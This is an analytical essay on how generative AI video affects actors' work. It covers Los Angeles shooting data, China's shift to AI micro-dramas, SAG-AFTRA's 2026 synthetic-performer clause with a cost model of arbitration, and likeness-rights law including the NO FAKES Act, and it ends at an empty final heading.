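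State subsidies kept some of these numbers from falling further. Film and television productions with a California tax credit shot for 505 days, up from 242 a year earlier. Excluding those productions, film and television shooting fell by 17%, from 1,721 days to 1,428. Some of the subsidized productions would have filmed in Los Angeles anyway, so the decline without the credit would probably have been smaller than 17%, but the credit could still be masking losses from AI or other causes.

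Commercials get no tax credit, and they are short enough for current video models, so they are a plausible place for AI to have taken work. But advertisers have also been moving money from television to social media, where they want less polished material. Shoot-day counts don't show whether an advertiser replaced a shoot with AI video or paid an influencer to film something instead. FilmLA linked the rise in online content to short shows made for phones, so people in Los Angeles were still finding more work in that format, even though AI has largely taken it over in China.

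### Studies of creative employment

National figures also can't establish how much of the job loss AI caused. Politano (2026) showed in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that the American film and television industry lost more than 100,000 jobs in four years, nearly a third of its total. Politano thought the clearest sign of AI's influence was that every digital branch of the arts was losing jobs while in-person entertainment grew. But social media would produce the same pattern, because a YouTube channel competes with a television series much more than with a concert. Politano admitted that AI's share was extremely difficult to prove, partly because media companies keep quiet about using it to avoid a backlash and protect their copyrights. Wilkins (2026) reported the losses under the headline *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, which goes well beyond what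 employment figures can establish.

Otis College (2026), a Los Angeles art school, concluded in April that AI "is not responsible" for recent job losses in California's creative economy. Its companion report made the weaker claim that AI was "not the main cause" (Otis College, 2026). The college found that film, television and sound employment in Los Angeles County had fallen 10% in a year, and that employment in the sector that combines performers with managers and independent artists had fallen 5%. The college blamed the end of the streaming boom and changes in media and advertising. Patrick Adler, one of the researchers, said half of the job losses came from forces specific to California and that employers used AI to complement workers rather than replace them, according to Snap Foundation's *2026 Otis College Report on the Creative Economy Focuses on AI's Impact* (2026). The foundation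 and Sony Pictures helped fund the research.

The date of the college's employment figures is a bigger problem than the funding. The figures stop at the end of September 2025, just as OpenAI was releasing Sora 2 and more than four months before Seedance 2.0. They are good evidence that AI did not cause the slump Hollywood was already in, but they don't cover what has happened since. The college also reported 2.1% growth in the number of creative professionals, but that figure comes partly from a forecasting model and includes designers and photographers as well as actors.

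Christos Makridis studied artists' pay using Gallup surveys and federal labor data. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, he reported little evidence so far that generative AI had broadly reduced their earnings. Another of his articles, *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, suggested that the work itself was changing first and might take up more of artists' time before their pay adjusted. An average across all artists could easily hide a large loss among film extras.

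The more pessimistic figures are weaker evidence. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026) reported UNESCO's warning that music creators could lose 24% of their revenue, but this is a projection for 2028. Critical Playground's *The Cultural Economy Under Pressure* cites a survey by the trade body Creative UK in which 66% of creative freelancers had seen their work decline since 2020, but only a little over a fifth reported an effect from generative AI.

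A loss too small for any of these studies to detect could still matter to an individual actor. *SAG-AFTRA bureaucracy purges the rank-and-file* (2026), a World Socialist Web Site article hostile to the union's leadership, cites a Los Angeles Times figure that only about 14% of SAG-AFTRA's members qualify for its health plan. The usual route to coverage in 2026 required $28,090 in union earnings. Assuming a round $1,000 a day, an actor who lost two of 30 days' work to synthetic performers would fall $90 short.

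### The collapse of live-action micro-dramas in China

The strongest evidence that AI video takes acting jobs comes from China and centers on Seedance 2.0. Micro-dramas are soapy serials made for phones, with episodes a minute or two long. PetaPixel's *AI is Killing Off Chinese Microdramas* (2026) cites an estimate by The Economist that they had created 700,000 jobs. Many crews shot them in Hengdian, a studio town in Zhejiang province.

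Producers released about 128,000 new micro-dramas in the first quarter of 2026, and 122,000 of them were AI-made, according to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026). Total output had grown nearly fourfold, so most of the AI shows cannot have displaced a live shoot, and AI's 95% share of releases does not measure how much human work it replaced. The number of live shoots is a better measure, and it also fell sharply. An executive in Xi'an estimated that live-action production had dropped 70–80%. In Hengdian, producers started three-quarters fewer short dramas than a year earlier and nearly 80% of studio space stood empty, according to DoNews' *基层演员，AI刀下第一鬼* (2026), a column on low-paid actors.

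Individual actors describe a sudden change. Junlin, a 24-year-old who plays assassins, worked seven days in June after working about 25 days a month in the spring, as McCarthy and Jiang reported in *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene*. Others received offers of 300 yuan (about $45) a day for leading roles that had paid thousands. Zhang Xiaolei had appeared in roughly 200 micro-dramas over two years, usually as a cruel billionaire. In 2026 he had one booking and was growing chilies for a living when Barmack wrote about him in *Will Audiences Watch AI Actors?*

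The savings were large enough to explain this. A live-action series in 2025 typically needed a crew of nearly 40 and cost 300,000 to 400,000 yuan, according to Caixin. One production firm told McCarthy and Jiang that five people could generate a two-hour project in about a week for roughly 15,000 yuan ($2,200).

But in late February, weeks after Seedance 2.0 appeared, Hongguo, a leading micro-drama platform owned by ByteDance, stopped guaranteeing mid-sized live-action producers a payment for each show. An internal review had found the subsidies too broad, and the company wanted higher profits. Some shoots would therefore have disappeared even without AI. One producer in Zhengzhou stopped live-action work after the cut, moved to AI because it was cheaper and looked better, and lost nearly half its staff.

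Hongguo later restored some support. By September it was guaranteeing about 300,000 yuan for a live-action project and 100,000 for an AI one, according to *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* (Tang, 2026). Live shooting had picked up only slightly, and people in the industry did not expect it to return to its 2025 level. This suggests that AI mattered more than the subsidy cut, although the new support was narrower than the old.

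These numbers may not predict what will happen in Hollywood. Chinese producers shot micro-dramas in about a week, with crews working 18 to 20 hours a day, and made as many as they could in the hope that one would become a hit. A business like that will adopt almost anything that cuts costs, but a studio that spends years on one film has more to lose if the performances are bad.

### Copied stars and replaced extras

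There is much less evidence that digital copies of stars are replacing their paid appearances. Joey Wang, famous for *A Chinese Ghost Story* (1987), licensed her younger likeness to a video game company for a reported seven-figure sum over three years. She had retired in 2004, so the copy didn't take a job from her, though it may have taken one from a younger actress. Other Chinese stars have complained about a lack of roles, but they haven't always blamed AI. According to the DoNews column, Jia Nailiang said he was too young to play elders and no longer suited to playing idols.

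Extras get far less for their faces. Tang described a casting director who offered Dai Zongqi, a 33-year-old actress with credits and a production company behind her, 500 yuan for a year's use of her face. Producers buying in bulk could get 50 faces for 10,000 yuan, or 200 yuan each, to use in one drama with no time limit. A licensed face is not a synthetic performer, but at these prices a producer can spend very little to avoid hiring someone for a small part.

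The 2026 contract concentrates on synthetics taking small parts in productions that otherwise use human actors, the kind of replacement for which there is the least evidence so far. Hengdian has more than 150,000 registered performers and only 700 to 800 jobs a day for ordinary extras, according to DoNews, but the extras lost much of that work because whole shoots disappeared. American employment figures don't separate extras or stunt performers from the rest of the industry.

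### Reese's forecast and the demand for human actors

Reese, who predicted that it was "likely over for us," also thought a film made by one person at a computer would be "tremendous" if that person had Christopher Nolan's talent, according to Deseret News (2026). But he expected people he loved to lose their careers. Evidence from China suggests that actors can lose work before AI films reach that quality. Small teams made many of the AI micro-dramas that put actors out of work there.

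RedShark News' *Seedance 2 AI Seriously Spooks Hollywood, Draws Condemnation* argued that Seedance probably would not kill Hollywood, since people had expected Sora 2 to do so and it had not. This is a fair warning against panicking over every release, but a false alarm about one model tells us little about a better one. The A.V. Club's *Deadpool & Wolverine writer thinks Hollywood's "over"* sided with a fan who thought the clip looked bad, an objection that gets weaker as the models improve.

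Evidence about Chinese audiences better supports Reese's view. Realistic "digital humans" appeared in 38% of the country's top 100 short-form shows, up from 7% a year earlier, Barmack reported. The AI lead of one hit, *The Girl Who Was Laid Off*, attracted more than 500,000 followers on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. On 23 October 2026 Chinese cinemas began showing a 100-minute AI feature with no live actors, the first to receive a national release permit. Distributors were willing to take the film, but its release doesn't show that many people will pay to see it.

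In the same market, human performers may do better among hits than among releases as a whole. AI accounted for more than 95% of new micro-dramas, but digital humans accounted for only 38% of the top 100. AI cartoons make up part of the difference. Live-action shows still reached Hongguo's top ten. Yang, an actress turned producer, told Tang that other AI dramas had matched the quality of *The Girl* without attracting the same attention.

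American studios promised in the 2026 contract to favor human performers. That promise is weaker evidence than actual hiring, but the small rise in feature filming in Los Angeles is at least consistent with the promise. Reese's forecast still looks premature for Hollywood, though it was roughly right within months for many actors in Hengdian.

Even if viewers continue to prefer human actors, that preference would protect some actors much better than others. Viewers may insist on a real star without noticing who plays a guard. Junlin told McCarthy and Jiang that AI could not replace a real person, then added, "But it might be able to replace me." Ten live-action hits can satisfy viewers who want human performances while employing only a small fraction of the actors who worked in Hengdian in 2025.

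## Whether bargaining and arbitration will deter studios as a fee would

Before a Hollywood studio could replace actors with AI, as producers did in Hengdian, it would have to notify SAG-AFTRA, bargain with it, and show for each human role that a synthetic performer brings "significant additional value". The union's leaders expect these duties to keep synthetics out of nearly all human roles, much as a fee would have. Their critics doubt the duties will constrain studios much.

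### The union leadership's case

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that producers explain their interest in synthetic performers by citing scenes too dangerous or physically impossible for a person, even a stunt performer. The required comparison with a digital replica removes most of that argument.

The process also takes time. The America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger* puts the bargaining window at about 26 days. Crabtree-Ireland had earlier estimated roughly a month for the whole process, including any arbitration. If both figures are right, an arbitrator would have less than a week to hear and decide a dispute about artistic merit, so a contested case would probably take more than a month. Meanwhile, the producer may have booked a stage, a location, a director and the rest of the cast.

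If the studio goes ahead without an agreement and loses in arbitration, it could owe more than the actor would have earned. The contract sets no ceiling on damages, but an arbitrator would still need a reason for choosing a particular amount, so the podcast's summary overstates the potential damages by calling them "unlimited".

Crabtree-Ireland also thinks not knowing the outcome will deter studios. He asked members worried about AI to remember that companies are unsure about it too, and said that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". This is plausible, because large companies often pay to avoid a risk they cannot estimate. But the union faces the same uncertainty. If it brought a weak case and lost, every studio would learn what kind of argument works.

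Andrew Rosen, who writes a newsletter for media executives and investors, took a similar view in The Medium's *Hollywood Just Drew a Line in the Sand on AI Actors* (2026). He thought the clause set a higher bar than the fee, which was based on the assumption that synthetics would inevitably replace people and only made studios pay for them. A studio can pay a fee without breaking its contract, but not lose an arbitration without having broken it. Even so, he wrote that the real "tell" would be "whether the arbitration clause is ever enforced".

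### The case for a ban or a fixed fee

In *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*, Welk described some actors who would see "anything short of an outright ban" as a failure by their union. Crabtree-Ireland answered on the podcast that the union could not enforce a ban against AI companies outside its contracts, and that studios legitimately feared falling behind those companies.

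The first half of that answer is weak because the clause the union accepted binds only the studios that signed it, as a ban would have. The second half explains why the studios would have refused a ban, but it counts against any effective restriction, because the more the clause deters signatories, the bigger the advantage it gives their competitors. Rosen made this complaint about the 2026 deal, comparing Hollywood with India, where a studio used AI to re-cut the 2013 hit *Raanjhanaa* despite its lead actor's public objection.

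The critics have a better argument for a fixed fee. To collect one, the union would have to show that a synthetic had played a human role and what an actor would have earned in it. The two sides could disagree about the earnings, but that dispute would be about money. Under the 2026 clause, they can also argue about whether the synthetic added anything to the film, whether a replica could have added the same thing, and whether the difference was "significant". They can also argue about the cautious statement that producers "do not intend" to use synthetics without such value.

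RedShark News' *No more strikes?* reported that critics within the union considered the standard too vague to hold and expected studios to test its limits. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reported that some members wanted tighter restrictions and warned that studios would face little constraint. Neither report names these critics, so it is hard to tell how many there were or what wording they preferred.

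In *Vote NO on the SAG-AFTRA tentative agreement*, published on the World Socialist Web Site, Hong Jian and Marc Wells (2026) urged members to reject the deal and strike. They mocked the leadership's talk of stability, asking "Stability for whom?" They called the four-year term the "single most significant concession" and argued that the union had "effectively removed the strike threat" for the years when AI would replace the most workers.

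The union would also have given up the right to strike during an ordinary three-year contract, so it conceded one extra year, from mid-2029 to mid-2030. That year could still hurt the union. If studios began using synthetics widely in 2028, it would have to rely on arbitration for about two years before it could threaten to stop production.

In a Hollywood Reporter interview relayed by Netflix Junkie's *SAG-AFTRA Leaders Defend Four-Year Contract Amid AI Concerns* (2026), Crabtree-Ireland defended the longer term, saying the union needed AI terms that "left us confident our members would be well cared for". This would hardly persuade a member who disliked those terms. Crabtree-Ireland could give a better reply by comparing synthetics with replicas. Improvements in AI video should make both better at about the same rate, so a studio's argument for choosing the synthetic need not get stronger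 as the technology advances. But synthetics do get cheaper, which affects how well arbitration deters studios.

### What the low turnout shows

The contract won 91% approval, but only about 19% of eligible members voted, so the result does not show what the whole membership thinks. RedShark News thought the low turnout left the size of the leadership's mandate open to question. Members also had to accept or reject the terms on pay, pensions, residuals and AI as a single package, so even those who voted yes may have disliked the clause on synthetics.

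The votes against are just as hard to interpret, because some members presumably voted no over their pensions. When the national board approved the deal by 89%, a handful of its members objected to the merger of the union's two pension plans. Peter Antico, a former candidate for secretary-treasurer, led the opposition to the merger and called it a "recipe for disaster".

Still, the turnout is some evidence against a large revolt over AI. To defeat the contract, about one in five nonvoters would have had to vote no, even if none of the others had voted yes. Critics who believed the deal endangered actors' jobs had three weeks to find those votes. They may have struggled because, as Dalton reported, the deal was widely expected to pass, which gives both supporters and opponents less reason to vote.

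### Comparing the two deterrents

Let *W* be what an actor would cost the producer for a role, *C* the cost of making a synthetic for it, and *F* the fee. On money alone, the fee deters the producer when

*C* + *F* > *W*.

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a fee equal to the actor's cost always meets this condition.

Under the 2026 contract the producer owes no set fee but has to go through bargaining and perhaps arbitration. Let *T* be the cost of the delay, including staff and lawyers, *p* the chance that the producer loses, and *D* the damages if it does. (*D* stood for a day's pay in the earlier calculation of the fee.) The process deters a producer that cares only about average cost when

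*C* + *T* + *pD* > *W*.

If the delay costs nothing, *pD* has to equal *W* to deter as well as the full fee. The union would have to win every time if damages equaled the actor's cost, and half the time if they were twice that. The union therefore gained a good deal by preventing a cap on damages at an actor's pay.

The figures below are illustrations, since no arbitrator has yet given a basis for estimating *p* or *D*. They assume $5,000 for delay and lawyers, and damages of twice the actor's cost. For the one-day role, they also assume the earlier round figures of $1,000 in pay and 20% in contributions, and a cost of $200 to make the synthetic.

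According to the Association of Talent Agents' summary, one new form of hiring for half-hour series guarantees at least $19,846 an episode for up to eight working days per episode. A season-long role of eight episodes would therefore cost about $190,500, including 20% in contributions. A synthetic performer is assumed to cost $50,000 for the same role, because it has to stay consistent for a whole season.

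| Role | Human actor | Synthetic with a fee equal to the actor's cost | Synthetic with arbitration, *p* = 25% | Synthetic with arbitration, *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One role, one day | $1,200 | $1,400 | $5,800 | $6,400 |
| Forty one-day roles, handled together | $48,000 | $56,000 | $37,000 | $61,000 |
| One role, eight episodes | $190,500 | $240,500 | $150,250 | $245,500 |

For a single day's work, arbitration deters studios far more than the fee would. The process costs $5,000, more than four times what the actor would, so hiring the actor is cheaper even for a producer certain to win. The timing also helps the union, because productions often cast small parts late. A producer that needs someone to play a waiter next week cannot wait 26 days to find out whether the union objects.

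That protection could disappear if a producer planned ahead and replaced many small parts at once. If bargaining over forty roles together still cost $5,000, that would be only $125 a role. With a 25% chance of losing, the producer would save $11,000 on average by using synthetics. The agents' summary does not mention whether a producer may combine roles. The union should resist letting producers do so, because viewers are least likely to notice when actors in small parts are replaced.

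Delay matters little for the season-long role, because a studio designs a recurring character months before filming and can bargain during that time. The union would need at least a 36% chance of winning to make the actor the cheaper choice. That threshold would be 71% if damages only matched the actor's cost, and 18% if they were four times that cost.

Cheaper AI video makes it harder for the union to deter studios. If the cost of the season-long synthetic fell from $50,000 to $10,000, the union would need a 46% chance of winning instead of 36%, with damages still at twice the actor's cost. A fee equal to the actor's cost would not become a weaker deterrent as AI video got cheaper.

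The model assumes that studios are indifferent to risk, which understates Crabtree-Ireland's argument about uncertainty. A studio might turn down an average saving of $40,250 if it came with a one-in-four chance of paying $381,000. It could also worry about bad publicity, since it has to tell the union what it is planning. The outcry over Tilly Norwood suggests that the backlash could be substantial for a leading role, but few people would get upset about a minor role such as a waiter.

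However, *p* also has to account for the chance that the union never finds out. A producer that hides a synthetic in a crowded scene might escape both a fee and arbitration. The union might also decide that a case isn't worth bringing. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026) lists a minimum of $257 for a day's work on the union's ultra-low-budget terms. Even if the same rules on synthetics apply to those films, twice that pay would be $514, less than the union would spend on arbitration. The union would have to bring the case on principle, whereas a fixed fee might be worth collecting if the producer reported what it owed.

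Most disputes would probably end in a settlement. In the season-long example with a 25% chance of losing, the studio's expected damages are $95,250, so it might offer the union $80,000 to let the synthetic go ahead. That would be a fee in practice, but the amount would depend on how each side rated its chances, and it would be well below the full fee of $190,500. If the synthetic improved the film, the studio's chance of losing would be small and it would pay little or nothing, whereas it would owe the full amount under the fee.

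Neither bargaining and arbitration nor a fee would do much for actors in micro-dramas, the format in which AI has displaced the most actors in China. If an AMPTP company makes a micro-drama now, pay is negotiable and some of the usual contract terms don't apply. The union can ask to discuss new terms once a company makes micro-dramas on more than an experimental basis. If the talks fail, the union can only publish recommendations for performers who negotiate for themselves. A fee based on what an actor would have earned would be small wherever actors are paid very little.

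### The chance of winning

Arbitrators have ruled against the union. In October 2025, the law firm MSK (2025) reported that it had defeated SAG-AFTRA on behalf of a major film studio that had reused scenes in a sequel. The union argued that the studio had to negotiate separately with the highly paid performers in those scenes. The arbitrator found that the contract required neither new negotiations nor extra payments in those circumstances.

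One case about old clips is very weak evidence about the value of *p*, especially when the account comes from the winning side. But it shows that the union can bring a case about the use of existing performances and get nothing. The union would be in a better position in a dispute over a synthetic, because the 2026 contract explicitly requires producers to bargain and to demonstrate the added value. A party that alleges a breach usually has to prove it, but here the producer would have to do much of the proving. If the evidence about a synthetic's artistic value was evenly balanced, the union should win.

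The vagueness that worries critics could therefore hurt studios too. The contract doesn't list approved uses or set a number of synthetics that a producer may use, so the producer has to persuade an arbitrator that its particular character was worth using, possibly before the film is finished. But arbitrators may be reluctant to overrule a director's artistic judgment, which is a risk for the union. If a respected director testifies that only a synthetic had the right strangeness for a part, an arbitrator with no experience of filmmaking could easily defer.

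The Loeb & Loeb lawyer Ivy Kagen Bierman says such cases could lead to firmer rules in the next contract. If she is right, the clause is partly a way to gather evidence, which would help the union in 2030 but do less for an actor who loses a role in 2027.

Scott Hervey and Matt Sugarman of another firm, Weintraub Tobin, discussed how the contract's notice, consent and pay rules may affect actors and producers. They advised entertainment lawyers to read the AI language in performers' contracts closely, according to The IP Law Blog. That is sound advice for an actor whose face a studio wants to copy, but it can't help one who loses a part to a synthetic performer and so never gets a contract. The union has to act for those actors, though it may not know who they are.

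### The clause since July 2026

No notice, bargaining or arbitration over a synthetic performer appears to have become public between 1 July 2026, when the contract took effect, and early December.

This silence is weak evidence that the clause deters anyone. Studios had described synthetics as hypothetical before they agreed to the clause, and in April 2024 the union knew of no widespread plan to use them under the much weaker 2023 rules. Five months is also a short time in film production, and a studio could have notified the union privately and then dropped the idea or reached a settlement. Stronger evidence would be a studio announcing a synthetic in a substantial role and then recasting the role with a human after bargaining.

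The first arbitration would have to settle questions the two sides left open. Suppose a studio generates a receptionist for all eight episodes of a comedy and argues that the character's slightly unnatural manner is part of the joke. The arbitrator would have to decide how much funnier the synthetic performer must be to add "significant" value, and whether the studio should have tried a replica of an actor first. The arbitrator might also decide whether money saved on the role and spent elsewhere on the production counts as value.

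Later arbitrators might not have to follow the ruling, but both sides would bargain with it in mind. The amount of the award could matter more to other studios than which side won. If the union won but the arbitrator awarded only what an actor would have cost for the receptionist role, studios would learn that losing costs little more than hiring the actor. On the figures above, the union would then need to win 71% of such cases to make hiring the actor cheaper.

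## What protects actors from AI tools outside the contract

The 2026 contract binds only its signatories, and neither ByteDance nor Ruairi Robinson, who posted the Cruise–Pitt video, is one. An arbitrator who can award damages against a studio therefore has no power over ByteDance. To act against the video, Tom Cruise would have to rely on the same laws as anyone else whose face a stranger has copied.

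### Copyright and the right of publicity

Copyright would not help him, because it covers neither a face nor a voice. The actress Cindy Lee Garcia tried to get around this after a producer paid her $500 for a small part in what she thought was an adventure film. He dubbed over her lines and used five seconds of her performance in *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic video that brought her death threats. Google refused to remove it from YouTube, so Garcia claimed copyright in her performance, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2015.

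Garcia had a practical reason to describe her complaint as a copyright complaint. Platforms usually comply when a copyright owner asks them to remove something, because doing so protects them from liability. Federal law gives them no such incentive when someone complains about a copied face, except that the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires them to remove sexual images.

California's right of publicity gives Cruise a better claim. The state's Civil Code lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. A plaintiff can claim $750 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, along with the defendant's profits.

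Judges have also developed a broader version of the right in California. In 1988 a federal appeals court considered a Ford commercial in which one of Bette Midler's former backing singers imitated her. The court held that the statute covered only Midler's real voice, but that Ford could owe her damages under the judge-made right for deliberately imitating a famous and distinctive voice. An AI voice is also an imitation, so an actor with a well-known voice may need the judge-made right too.

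ByteDance would be a more attractive defendant than Robinson, who posted a 15-second joke. Cruise could argue that each clip is a product that ByteDance sells with his face in it. ByteDance would presumably reply that it did not knowingly use his face, since a customer chose the subject. That reply would work better against a claim under the statute, because the judge-made right does not require knowledge.

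The statute protects extras as well as stars, but an extra would struggle to use it because an award of $750 would cover little of a lawyer's time. The loser also has to pay the winner's legal fees, so an extra who sued ByteDance and lost could owe far more than the claim was worth.

Robinson's main defense would be free expression. California courts ask whether a work turns the celebrity's likeness into something new or mostly reproduces it. In 2001 the state's Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with realistic drawings of the Three Stooges. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled against the maker of a video game that showed college football players playing football. Robinson's video resembles the works in these cases, since it shows Cruise in the kind of scene he is famous for. Robinson could cite the case Olivia de Havilland lost in 2018 over a television series in which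 Catherine Zeta-Jones played her, but Zeta-Jones used her own face.

### False endorsement and newer state laws

Federal trademark law lets a celebrity sue anyone who misleads customers into thinking that the celebrity endorses a product. The singer Tom Waits won a case partly on that ground over a corn-chip commercial that imitated his voice. The law would help Cruise if ByteDance advertised Seedance with his face. It would do little against Robinson's post, because nobody would assume Cruise had approved the fight after reading that it came from a two-line prompt. It does even less for unknown actors, since customers must recognize a person to be misled about what that person endorses. Courts also allow films and other expressive works more freedom than ordinary advertising.

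Some states have passed laws aimed at AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people against simulations of their voices and lets them sue the maker of a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. An app that sold only imitations of Cruise would be covered. Seedance probably would not, because it generates whatever a customer describes, including people who do not exist. California's recent laws require consent for digital replicas of dead performers and void some vague replica clauses in living performers' contracts, so they do not help Cruise against ByteDance.

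### Platforms and foreign defendants

Cruise would also have trouble suing X, which hosted the video. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most claims over material provided by others. It has an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception includes state rights of publicity. The court that covers California ruled in 2007 that these rights are not included, while the court that covers Pennsylvania ruled in 2021 that they are, in a case about a newscaster whose photograph appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook.

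ByteDance would have more difficulty using Section 230 to defend Seedance. The law protects a company only from liability for content that others provide, and Seedance generated the video itself, even if a user wrote the two-line prompt.

A California court also needs a sufficient connection between the defendant and the state. In February, ByteDance could have argued that it offered Seedance 2.0 only in China, but that argument weakened once it sold the model to CapCut users in the United States. In October 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that ByteDance must face a suit accusing it of scraping YouTube videos to train AI, including its MagicVideo model, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). That case concerns training data rather than anyone's likeness, but it shows that ByteDance can be sued in an American court despite its Chinese headquarters.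 Even if a Chinese court would not enforce an American judgment, ByteDance could lose some of its American revenue if a judge ordered it to stop selling the model in the United States.

### Actors who have sued

As of early December 2026, no actor appears to have sued over a Seedance video. In March, the European Commission's IP Helpdesk knew of no notable lawsuit of any kind over the model. Audet & Partners, an American law firm, has since advertised for performers who might have a claim, in *Unauthorized AI Use of Actor Voices and Likeness from Seedance 2.0*.

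The closest case is in China, where the actress Zhao Liying has reportedly sued Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video business, and the operator of its micro-drama platform Hongguo for using her likeness without permission. A Beijing court scheduled a hearing for 10 November, according to Li (2026), *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse*. Social media users had posted clips of AI dramas on Hongguo whose characters looked and sounded like her. Nobody has publicly established which model generated them, so the case concerns ByteDance as a distributor, not as the maker of Seedance.

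Zhao may have a simpler claim in Beijing than Cruise would in Los Angeles. An intellectual property lawyer told Li that an AI image can infringe Chinese portrait rights if the public can identify the person, even if it isn't an exact copy. Viewers' comments can serve as evidence of that, and distributors may be liable as well as producers. China's Supreme People's Court also issued an opinion in September that training an AI on someone's voice without consent and generating recognizable speech from it may infringe their rights. From 1 November regulators ran a two-month campaign against "face theft" and "voice theft" in micro-dramas. These rules apply in the country where ByteDance has its headquarters, but an American actor would have to sue there.

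A court can recognize an actor's legal right without granting a remedy. Kenjiro Tsuda, a Japanese voice actor, sued TikTok over an anonymous account that had narrated more than 180 videos about urban legends in what sounded like his voice. The defense argued that the voice was AI-generated and only resembled his. On 30 September, a Tokyo court recognized a legal right to one's voice for the first time in Japan, according to *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026). The ruling should help other voice actors, but the court dismissed Tsuda's demand that the videos be deleted because the account had already closed.

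### What the NO FAKES Act would do

SAG-AFTRA wants Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act to fill the gaps in American law. The committee version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every person a federal right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or likeness. It defines a replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person.

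The right would be a property right, but nobody could sell it outright during their lifetime or lose it in bankruptcy. An adult could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed agreement with a reasonably specific description of the use. This partly addresses the worry that an actor who badly needs money might permanently give up control of their likeness, although ten years can be most of a career. The ten-year limit would not apply to licenses under a union contract that addresses replicas, so SAG-AFTRA members would depend on what the union had negotiated. After a person's death, the right would last ten years, and heirs who kept using the likeness could renew it, up to a total of 70 years.

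Platforms would have to remove an unauthorized replica "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" after a valid notice, or risk liability. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that matched the replica's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a specific piece of material. The bill would count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, so platforms could not claim that law's immunity.

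If the bill had been law in February, Cruise could have sent X a notice, and X would have had to take down the video and any matching copies that users uploaded later. A newly generated fight would not have matched the video's digital fingerprint, so Cruise would have needed to send another notice. SAG-AFTRA could have sent the notices with his permission, but it could not have sued on its own behalf, whereas a record company could sue over a replica of a singer it has under exclusive contract.

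Under the bill, Cruise and Pitt could apparently each have sued Robinson for at least $5,000. His statement that he had used Seedance would not have protected him, because the bill rules out labels and disclaimers as a defense. This supports the union's position on labeled fakes. He could still have relied on the exception for satire and parody, with a better argument for the version about Jeffrey Epstein than for a plain fistfight. Other exceptions cover news, commentary, scholarship, many biographical works and "fleeting or negligible" uses.

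Under the bill, ByteDance would probably not have been liable for making the tool. The committee's text covers only making a replica available to the public, although Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, summarized the bill as covering those who "produce or distribute" unauthorized replicas. A toolmaker is liable only if its product is primarily designed to copy specifically identified people without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. Otherwise, the bill shields the company from liability for replicas its customers publish. ByteDance would lose that protection if it advertised Seedance as a way to make Tom Cruise videos, but customers using it that way would not be enough.

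The shield is the bill's biggest weakness for actors. The bill lacks the opt-in rule SAG-AFTRA wants, so ByteDance could let anyone generate videos of Cruise and leave him to find them and complain. Sean Astin warned Congress that a fake may already have spread by then.

There is a reasonable case for limiting toolmakers' liability, because without the shield, a company that sold ordinary editing software could face claims for whatever its customers did. But Congress could protect those companies and still require an AI company to block an actor's name and face once the actor had asked. This opt-out rule would be weaker than what the union wants, but it would stop the model from making the same fake again.

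### Objections to the bill

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, criticized the previous version of the bill in 2025. It predicted that platforms would remove lawful speech, build crude filters and expose anonymous users on the word of the person complaining. All these objections could still apply to the committee's text, though some are stronger than others.

The objection about lawful speech is the most serious. A platform avoids liability by removing a video after a notice, but owes at least $25,000 if it wrongly leaves the video up. To contest the removal, the user has to provide a notarized signature and contact details, then wait at least 14 days, and the platform may still choose not to restore the video. Few people would do all that for a joke, and a joke about the week's news would be out of date by the time it was restored.

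Under the bill, anyone who knowingly misrepresents a video as unauthorized in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider in good faith whether the video is satire counts as a knowing misrepresentation. This penalty should discourage a star's lawyers from sending notices automatically. The bill also limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed a video was not a replica, but not if it reasonably mistook a replica for parody. Extending the limit to that mistake would give platforms a reason to leave up the videos that civil-liberties groups most want to protect.

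The fear of general surveillance is a weaker objection to the NO FAKES Act, because the U.S. Senate text explicitly rejects a general duty to monitor and requires only fingerprint matching. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported instead that platforms would have to monitor all AI-generated likenesses. Matching can still go wrong, because the same clip may be harmless fun on one account and evidence in a critic's argument on another.

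The bill would let an actor obtain a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an anonymous user, without a judge first deciding whether the complaint has merit. Tsuda's case shows why actors want this power, since he was dealing with an anonymous account. But a politician could use the same procedure to identify a satirist. Requiring a judge's approval would slow actors down somewhat but make such abuse much harder.

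Technology companies also have reasons to object to the bill. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per video, which would hurt a small company much more than Google. The bill would also leave in place most state laws on replicas that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's, so companies would not get a single national rule. The counterargument is that a single rule would take away rights actors already have. S&P Global (2026) reported that major technology firms nevertheless backed the bill, alongside Hollywood and the recording industry. Its shield for general-purpose tools gives companies that make video models a good reason to support it.

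### The bill's progress in Congress

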